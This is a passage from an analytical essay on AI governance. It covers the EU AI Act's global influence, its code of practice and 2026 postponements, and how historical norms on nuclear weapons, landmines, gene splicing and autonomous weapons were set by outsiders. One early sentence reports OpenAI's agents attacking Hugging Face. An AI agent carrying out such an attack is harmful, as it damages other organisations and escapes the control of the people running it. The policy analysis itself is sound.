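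But officials can't use these powers on events they don't know about. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. Britain's AISI, which has no legal powers, had tested the earlier Mythos Preview in the same month Anthropic announced it. The European agency isn't the AI Office and may have wanted the model for other purposes, but the contrast suggests that a government can get access sooner by having a developer's trust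 than by having a large market.

The last condition, that separate versions are expensive, holds only for some rules. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about how a company trains or tests its model tends to apply everywhere. Filters, features and release dates are much cheaper to vary by country.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI signed all three that summer. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers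 did not sign either.

Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do. Signing offers limited protection. *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. The Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

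The three leaders' signatures are only modest evidence of European power. All three had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so they already had what its main safety rule required. The copyright chapter is limited as evidence for a similar reason. Signatories promise that their web crawlers will obey websites' requests not to be crawled, but OpenAI and Google had offered websites ways to refuse since 2023.

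Some of the code's lesser-known requirements are a better test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Most companies weren't already doing this. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frontier safety frameworks, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

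A company has only one board and one set of executives, so it can't reorganise them just for Europe. If the median score rises among signatories and stays at zero among non-signatories, the EU will have changed how American companies govern themselves. California's SB 53 makes the comparison harder, because it also requires large developers to describe their internal governance.

Two other European rules reach people elsewhere almost automatically. Once a developer publishes a summary of its training content to satisfy the Commission, a novelist in Ohio can read it too. A company that generates an image can't know whether somebody will post it in Europe, so the simplest way to comply with the Act's labelling rules is to mark every image. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on labelling. OpenAI already used both of the code's marking systems and has recently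 extended them to audio. This is consistent with European rules having a de facto effect abroad, though China and other countries also require labels.

### What companies kept out of Europe

Companies have also responded to European rules by releasing products later or not at all. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after it opened in most of the world. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU more than two months after releasing it in the United States. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until April 2025. In 2024, Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from European developers, blaming unpredictable regulation.

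These cases provide little evidence about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025. Where companies or regulators gave a reason, it was usually data protection or competition law. The cases show that companies can treat Europe separately when a rule concerns a feature or a release date. But most of the delays lasted months, so the companies evidently wanted the market enough to adapt.

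The most serious interruption came in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so Americans lost access too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls around the end of June without ever explaining them, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

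The order exposed a limit that Bradford's conditions don't cover. A large market gives a government power over companies that want to sell there, but that power doesn't help if the seller's own government forbids the sale.

### Which countries copied the Act

Among countries with significant AI developers, South Korea came closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, imposes extra duties on "high-impact" systems and on the largest models, much as the EU does. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier company. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed laws at the end of 2025 that also sort AI systems by risk. Brazil's Senate approved a bill along European lines in December 2024, but the country still has no such law. Canada's comparable bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

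A law's similarity to the AI Act doesn't prove copying, since regulators in many fields sort products by risk. But the Act was the first major AI law to do so, and drafters elsewhere almost certainly knew about it. The de jure effect so far looks real but limited, because other countries have borrowed the Act's structure more readily than its penalties.

Mok offers several reasons why Europe has had less influence over AI than over data privacy. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, which the EU finds harder to organise than laws because its members have separate industrial policies. Many countries also want their own companies to build models trained on their own languages and cultures. A government with such plans is less likely to adopt a foreign law that might burden those companies. These reasons would apply even if Europe understood AI well,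 though a stronger European industry would give other governments a reason to think the Act does no harm.

### What the EU postponed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted them on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The changes are now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

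| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | In force |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged | In force |
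| Machine-readable marks on AI content from systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | In force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Postponed |

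The high-risk rules were central to the Act when the Commission proposed it in 2021, and they were the rules Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident would have a worldwide effect. That forecast will now remain untested until at least 2028. In early 2025, the EU had also abandoned a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI.

Observers disagree about how much the EU gave up. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay matters more than she suggests for anyone hoping the Act would become a world standard, because other governments can now wait to see whether Europe ever applies it.

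### Why Brussels retreated

The official explanation for the retreat is that preparations for applying the Act ran late. The Act relied on European standards bodies to turn its high-risk rules into technical detail, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard appeared only in October 2026. National governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising the market. A retreat forced by Europe's weak position in AI would support the claim that rule-makers need a technical lead, but the expertise lacking here was mainly in writing and supervising standards, and a European frontier model would not have supplied it.

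The Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that inconsistent and restrictive regulation was holding them back. The AI changes were part of a much wider programme. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten simplification packages, which also cover farming, chemicals, cars and environmental rules. Europe is a major producer in several of those fields, so weak technology can't explain the whole programme.

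Lobbying also had an effect. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused but proposed its own delay four months later. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, traces the pressure back to the negotiation of the Act, when technology companies and member states won exceptions. Governments led by France, for instance, got national security uses excluded.

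American pressure is harder to assess. Vice President JD Vance told Europeans in February 2025 to ease their technology rules, and Trump threatened tariffs against countries that regulated American technology companies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Europe 2031: a response and call for open ended inquiry*, quotes an account of American diplomats in Brussels calling for the Act's suspension. It argues that American companies and officials are exploiting Europe's technical weakness to get deregulation, which combines two of the explanations.

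The pattern of delays is evidence against American pressure as the main cause. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect American frontier companies, and began to enforce them on schedule. It postponed the high-risk rules, which burden European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, though also American companies that sell high-risk software. A Commission that was mainly trying to please Washington would have had good reason to postpone the general-purpose rules instead. The Commission also fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, despite Trump's threats.

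Europe's technical position probably helped weaken the rules indirectly, by making politicians more anxious about anything that might slow European companies down. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, largely to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. They would probably have tried harder if they had had a frontier company to protect, so a stronger industry might have made the rules even weaker.

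### Is market access enough?

Chivot and Castro predicted in 2019 that Europe would be severely limited in shaping AI ethics unless it led in the technology. The EU has done better than they predicted at writing rules and getting the leading companies to accept them. It has done worse at persuading other governments, and it has yet to show that it can force a frontier company to do something expensive.

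Csernatoni also thinks Europe needs its own technology, but she thinks an EU that loosens its rules to catch up could end up "stripped of both technological autonomy and regulatory sway". She sees the real obstacles as scarce investment, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. According to figures she takes from Draghi, venture investment in AI in 2023 was $68 billion in the US, $15 billion in China and $8 billion in Europe. Deregulation won't close a gap that large, and it gives up influence Europe already has.

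Others think Europe can do without frontier developers. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe has most to gain from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI that others make. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* recommends that Europe use access to its market as leverage to oblige developers to make their models interchangeable, so that customers could switch suppliers without costly retraining.

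That proposal addresses the main weakness of market power, which is that using it would harm Europe. If the Commission barred the best model, European companies would have to use a worse one while their American competitors kept it. The further ahead the model was, the less believable a threat to bar it would be. Experts whom the Commission consulted warned that weaker models are an imperfect substitute, according to its *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. Easy switching would reduce the harm from losing any one supplier, but it would not help if Washington cut off all the American models at once.

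A fine is a more credible threat than a ban because Europeans can keep using the model while the company pays. The company could still respond by leaving, but three leading suppliers are competing for the same customers, and any that left would lose its share to the other two. So European power over frontier companies depends partly on no company having a clear lead. A company that was far ahead could refuse European rules and expect its customers to complain to the EU.

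### The case for European capability

The June order made the argument about capability more urgent by showing that a European company can lose its best AI tools overnight. It came within days of the publication of *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe becomes irrelevant after misjudging how fast AI would advance. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, noted that the scenario had placed a similar American restriction in 2029. One accurate guess doesn't make the rest of the scenario likely.

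In September a group of economists, politicians and computer scientists published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group. Its members include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, who oversaw EU competition policy for a decade. Vestager said Europe must not become "a playground for foreign powers", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*.

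The group considers guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial, but it focuses on access to foreign models because building European ones would cost so much. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026) estimates that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion over the first three years. That is at least as much as the highest estimate of Anthropic's computing commitments, and the EU would be starting from behind.

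The strategy concerns prosperity, security and control over how AI affects Europeans. The group explicitly left out the question of how to ensure that people develop and use AI in a human-centred way. It did not argue that Europe must build frontier models to influence AI ethics, so the strategy does not support Castro's position. Leicht, one of the lead researchers, doubts that middle powers can bind the United States. Securing access is consistent with that doubt because it requires a bargain with American suppliers rather than authority over them.

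To strengthen Europe's bargaining position, the group wants it to raise its share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. Because world capacity is also growing, Europe would have to more than triple its own. If world capacity grew fivefold by 2030, Europe would need fifteen times what it has today. Some of the centres would run American models, which would give the models' developers a reason to keep supplying Europe. But much of the hardware would sit idle if Washington stopped them from doing so.

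The EU is already moving towards more investment and lighter rules. On 30 November its special envoy for industrial AI presented the Commission with a plan for simpler rules, faster certification and more money. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports his deadline. Faster certification need not weaken the AI Act, and might even save the high-risk rules if it gets the missing standards finished. Simpler rules could weaken the Act if Brussels starts to treat each postponement as a substitute for investment.

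The strategy's other source of leverage is ASML. An alliance of willing European countries could in principle threaten to restrict sales of the company's chipmaking machines if the United States cut off access to frontier models. But the United States already has strong influence over who can buy those machines. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* judges that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain, and Europe could use ASML much more easily alongside the United States than against it.

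## Have people without a technology set the rules for it before?

People without a technology have helped set rules for it before, though they were generally better at starting a norm than at getting the technology's owners to give anything up. In 1958, Ireland asked the United Nations to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It had no bomb, no plans to build one and no market that a nuclear power needed, whereas the European Union can at least fine an AI company. Ten years later, Ireland's proposal had become a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union both signed. Some campaigns to limit nuclear weapons, landmines, gene splicing and autonomous weapons were led by people who had the technology, and others by people who didn't.

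### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, people or groups they call norm entrepreneurs campaign for a norm before it is widely accepted. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and the wounded in war. Dunant had no army, so he and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war.

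Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Governments then adopt it even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to be well thought of. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit. Few people today debate, for example, whether medics should have immunity or women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed, and about forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to let women vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so the most powerful states did not lead. Many norms never reach a tipping point. Some suffrage campaigners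 also campaigned against alcohol, with much less success abroad.

Finnemore and Sikkink called a state critical if a norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain, which both produced landmines, were critical to the landmine ban, but a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because others admire it. Many admired South Africa under Nelson Mandela, and its support for the ban influenced other governments, especially in Africa.

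By the practical test, the United States and China would be critical to any norm about training frontier AI, and Ireland would not. Under the theory, then, the owners of a technology are important in getting a norm adopted but have no special role in thinking of it or campaigning for it.

Finnemore and Sikkink's model of how norms spread is better at describing the past than at predicting. They acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms reach a tipping point, or could say beforehand when one would. The model also risks circular reasoning, since it is easy to call a state critical after a norm has failed without its support.

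### Nuclear weapons

Aneurin Bevan, the British Labour Party's spokesman on foreign affairs, made a famous argument for keeping a technology in order to have a say over it. In October 1957, Labour's annual conference debated a motion to renounce Britain's nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Time's *Foreign news ready for power* reported that Bevan told delegates he was as strongly against the bomb as ever, but that the motion would "send the British Foreign Secretary naked into the conference chamber". His speech drew howls of protest, but the motion lost heavily.

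Bevan thought that a country needed the weapon, and alliances built around it, to bargain over its abolition. He was not asking for a technical lead, since Britain was well behind the United States and the Soviet Union. Later events partly support him. Britain was one of the three countries that negotiated the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But it was also a close American ally with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and might have been included without the weapon. Bevan's own standard was higher than a test ban. He told the conference that the question was how to get "the damn thing destroyed", but Britain still has nuclear weapons, and in 2021 it raised its stockpile limit to 260 warheads.

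Ireland had no nuclear weapons, but it helped shape the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, withdrew his first draft resolution in 1958 after 44 countries abstained on the main paragraph. He kept proposing the idea, and in December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. It called for an agreement in which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or help others make them, and other states would not make or acquire any. American and Soviet diplomats drafted most of the treaty, but its first two articles follow the Irish formula closely. When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, Ireland was the first country to sign.

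This is a good example of an outsider setting the agenda and supplying the core of a text, but a less clear one of an outsider getting its way against the owners of a technology. The superpowers were slow to agree, partly because the United States had been considering sharing nuclear weapons with its allies. By the late 1960s, though, both wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own. The non-nuclear states insisted on something in return and got a promise of negotiations "in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline, and nearly sixty years later nine countries have nuclear weapons.

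The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did change how other countries behaved. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have the bomb by the 1970s. American protection probably dissuaded some of them, but the treaty gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building one. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

States without nuclear weapons later tried to ban them outright. In July 2017, after a ten-year campaign by a coalition of activist groups, 122 countries voted for a treaty that prohibits possessing them. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined the treaty since. More than seventy countries have joined, over a third of the world's states, so the ban has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's numerical threshold without any critical state. The treaty has had some effect on investment. Six months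 after the vote, ABP, one of Europe's largest pension funds, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. There is no sign that the treaty has led any government to give up a nuclear weapon.

### Landmines

Six organisations that treated mine victims, cleared mines or documented abuses founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first addressed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrict the weapons. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting every willing state back to Ottawa to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

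By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, sixty states, about a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines by May 1997. Austria drafted the treaty and Norway hosted the negotiations, under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. Under consensus rules, it could have held up the treaty until it got them. Instead, the other governments refused, the United States withdrew, and more than 120 countries signed in December. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

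The landmine treaty is limited evidence that people without a technology can set the rules for it. Mines are cheap and simple, and many of the states that led the treaty process had stocks of their own. Canada destroyed its last mines just before the signing. These countries had the technology, though they were less powerful than the United States and Russia. The campaigners were outsiders whose expertise came from surgery and mine clearance, and they could describe the injuries mines cause better than most of the people who made mines.

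The ban also seems to have influenced some states that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, wrote that the United States had made no new landmines, had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had paid more than any other country to clear them. The treaty doesn't explain all of this. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, noted that American transfers of mines to Ukraine in 2024 broke a 32-year moratorium on exports, so the moratorium began in 1992, five years before the treaty. President Clinton was also an early supporter of a ban, so American restraint may have owed as much to domestic opinion as to the treaty.

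Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that another sign of a norm is that those who break it feel they have to explain themselves. They argued that the United States would not have kept justifying its mines in Korea if there were no norm against them. By this test the norm was real, but it had limits. Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, and Landmine Monitor judged that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea still appeared able to produce them.

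The war in Ukraine has damaged the landmine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave, and Finland and Poland followed that summer, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). All five cited regional security. According to Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, a member must give six months' notice and can't leave while it is at war. Ukraine, which is at war, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty didn't allow this. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. In December 2025, Hegseth rescinded the American policy that had largely confined landmines to Korea and let commanders decide where to use them.

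ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that the treaty still binds 162 countries, now that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about twice as many as in 2013, and 84% of them were civilians. Many of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria and had nothing to do with the withdrawals. The five countries that left the treaty had accepted it until they thought they needed mines to defend themselves against a country that had never joined.

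### Gene splicing

The limits on gene splicing came from the people who invented it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, learned to join DNA from different organisms. He planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including the inventors of the most practical method, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better.

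As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to risk. A harmless experiment could be done on an ordinary bench, while a more dangerous one would need a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They recommended against doing the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for anyone it funded.

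This is strong evidence that people at the front of a field can set norms quickly. Berg's group knew which experiments were risky and which laboratories could do them. Its members were also among the people best placed to do those experiments, so the request meant giving up work of their own. Few outsiders could have shown that kind of commitment in 1974, and it is hard to imagine a campaign group getting laboratories around the world to stop within weeks.

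But the scientists who organised the meeting also limited its agenda to laboratory safety, largely leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Some researchers hoped that regulating themselves would prevent legislation, and it may have helped. Congress considered several bills on gene splicing in 1977 and 1978 but passed none after scientists lobbied against them.

Outsiders had more success locally. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier gene-splicing experiments at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board of residents who were not experts in the field, including a nurse and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work resume under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions, and the council made these recommendations law in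 1977. The residents were able to question the scientists without knowing how to splice genes, but they relied on rules that scientists had written.

Competition soon tested the guidelines. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. By then the first gene-splicing companies had formed. Private companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines, although most said they would follow them. The NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most experiments were safe, so the Asilomar rules never had to restrain a large industry for long.

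### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets without a person making the decision. Campaigners began calling for a ban in 2012, and governments agreed the next year to discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). CCW members had set a precedent in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before anybody had used them in war. The Red Cross and other groups had pressed for that ban. Few armies relied on such lasers, so the major powers lost little by agreeing, whereas autonomous weapons are already much more useful to them.

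The states that own the weapons have also written norms. The Pentagon adopted a policy in 2012 that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that more than fifty countries have endorsed. Both texts constrain the United States much less than a treaty would, since it can change its policy at any time and nobody can enforce the declaration.

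By October 2026 a treaty on autonomous weapons had wide support. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on these weapons. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat handling the issue at the CCW's November conference in Geneva, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) named the seven as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. It also cited a count by campaigners of 98 states, about half of all countries, that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

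The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Since the CCW works by consensus, either could block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the final days:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol.
2. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they still dispute.
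3. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
5. By half past three, states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the prohibitions were gone.

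The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST reported that the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

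Løvold's reading is more convincing than the chair's, though the chair has a point that after 13 years of talks governments have at least agreed to write something. The United States and Russia kept their veto over the content and legal status of the text, so the majority gained a process but very little power over the result. Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere, as the landmine campaign did after 1996. The General Assembly is an obvious place because no country has a veto there. It could probably adopt a treaty without the United States and Russia, but the treaty would not bind them.

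### The cases side by side

| Norm | Who began it | Did they have the technology? | Did its possessors obey? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Ireland | No | Mostly, but they kept their own weapons | 10 years to a treaty (1958–1968) |
| Ban nuclear weapons | Campaign groups and non-nuclear states | No | No | 10 years to a treaty (2007–2017) |
| Ban landmines | Campaign groups, then Canada and other middle states | The groups didn't, but many of the states did | Most members did, the United States partly, Russia not at all | 5 years to a treaty (1992–1997) |
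| Limit gene splicing | Leading biologists | Yes | Almost entirely | 2 years to official guidelines (1974–1976) |
| Restrict autonomous weapons | Campaign groups, then a coalition of states | The groups didn't, and the states vary | No binding rule exists | 13 years of talks so far (2013–2026) |

The insiders set rules fastest, and their rules were the best obeyed, which supports the view that being near the front helps. But they also had an easier task. Berg's group needed a few hundred colleagues and one American agency to agree to precautions that let most of their work continue, while the others wanted scores of governments to give up weapons. The two successful treaties also owed much to how they treated the most powerful states, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of them and the landmine treaty went ahead without them.

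### What carries over to AI

Bevan's argument is very close to the one Anthropic and OpenAI have made for being at the frontier. The nuclear record suggests that having the technology can get a country into the negotiations, and that having it then becomes a reason to keep it. Ireland's example suggests that a country without the technology can influence a treaty's text, provided that the countries that have it come to want roughly the same thing.

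The leading AI countries and companies will probably be most willing to accept rules that mainly restrict others. One possible AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the current leaders keep training the most dangerous models and stop anyone else from starting. Countries without frontier companies could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to the models and limits on the leaders too. The nuclear states' 1968 promise to negotiate disarmament was vague, which is a good reason to insist on a date for those limits.

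A treaty among outsiders, like the one on landmines, would work for some AI norms but not others. A country that gives up its mines makes its own fields safer even if its neighbours keep theirs. Similarly, a country that bans police from using face recognition protects its own citizens whatever other countries do. But a promise not to train dangerous models achieves very little if the country making it has no frontier company. Norms about frontier development need the participation of the United States and China, or of the companies themselves.

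#### Private developers

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and commanded the armies that laid most of the mines, so a treaty could bind them directly. Private companies train frontier AI, and a treaty would reach them only through national laws. But campaigners can also pressure the companies themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink mentioned environmentalists who did this to polluting companies, as in the campaign against McDonald's foam burger boxes. Three companies had the strongest public models in December 2026, so a norm that all three adopted would cover most of the frontier without a UN vote.

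AI companies would be hard to hold to a voluntary pause. Berg's colleagues mostly depended on one public funder, which could cut off anyone who broke the rules. No single funder has that power over the AI companies. In the insulin race, even university scientists began to cut corners when a prize was close. AI companies would face that pressure from the first day of a pause, with far more money at stake.

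#### Fast change

Landmines changed little between 1992 and 1997, so the campaigners could spend five years on a treaty and still ban the right thing. In 2026, the best open-weight AI models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If a treaty about today's most capable models took as long as the one on landmines, it would arrive long after anyone could download equally capable ones.

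Rules about conduct should last longer than rules about particular systems. A rule that developers let outsiders test a model before release will still make sense in five years, while a threshold for computing power may not. The laser ban suggests that timing also matters. Governments gave up blinding lasers before their armies depended on them, but they started talks on autonomous weapons when drones were already widespread on the battlefield. By that reasoning, norms against AI abilities that nobody sells yet should be easier to agree on than norms against those that already make money.

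#### Hard verification

The Non-Proliferation Treaty works as well as it does partly because a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to make, and which international inspectors can count. Landmines are harder to count, but they leave evidence in hospitals and fields, so a campaign group can publish a yearly survey of who uses them.

AI leaves less evidence. A large data centre is easy to find by its size and power use, but an outside observer can't tell whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. A copy of a finished model fits on a few hard drives. Autonomous weapons already pose this problem, since a software update can let a drone fire without human permission. Inspectors of frontier AI would therefore need access to the computers and the people who run them, which is closer to what Amodei has offered evaluators than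 to anything in the landmine treaty. Controls on advanced chips may be the closest equivalent to controls on uranium, because only a few companies can make the chips.

#### Which harms move people

Finnemore and Sikkink reported research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to victim is short. Landmines meet both conditions, and photographs of the injured helped greatly in winning support for the campaign against them. Some AI harms meet them too. Hardly anyone needs an explanation of why AI should not produce sexual images of real children, and the EU added a ban to the AI Act while it was postponing other parts. Loss of control over a future AI system has no victims to photograph, and explaining the danger takes a long argument. Campaigners against it may therefore need experts more than the landmine campaign did,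 though not necessarily experts who build the systems.

Scholars disagree about how much the kind of harm matters, so the theory does not settle this. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Richard Price, who argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many legal ones, and that the ban on them survived partly because people associated them with poison, which was already forbidden. Supporters of an AI norm might likewise do better by attaching it to an existing rule. For example, the long-standing ban on biological weapons can cover a model that helps someone make a virus, but no such rule exists for AI that automates AI research.

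#### Restraint when a rival has none

Poland left the landmine treaty for much the same reason that Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. Each decided that a limit it had accepted was too dangerous to keep while a rival ignored it. Both explained their decisions at length, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test suggests that they still recognised a norm. The United States has never joined the treaty, but it largely followed the norm for more than twenty years in which it had little need for landmines. AI companies need better models every few months, so a norm of restraint will probably face its hardest test much sooner.

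## What have outsiders changed in AI?

Outsiders have changed how AI companies behave, though AI has no equivalent of the landmine treaty. In one case, researchers measured the change. In 2018 two researchers showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and the companies they named cut those errors within months. Other outsiders have since examined a frontier company from the inside, won local votes on data centres and published hundreds of ethical principles, with mixed results.

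### The face-analysis audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of light-skinned people (80% and 86%), so a program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

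Overall, the programs were right 88% to 94% of the time. But they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Worse photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied most. They found the same pattern, and every mistake Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

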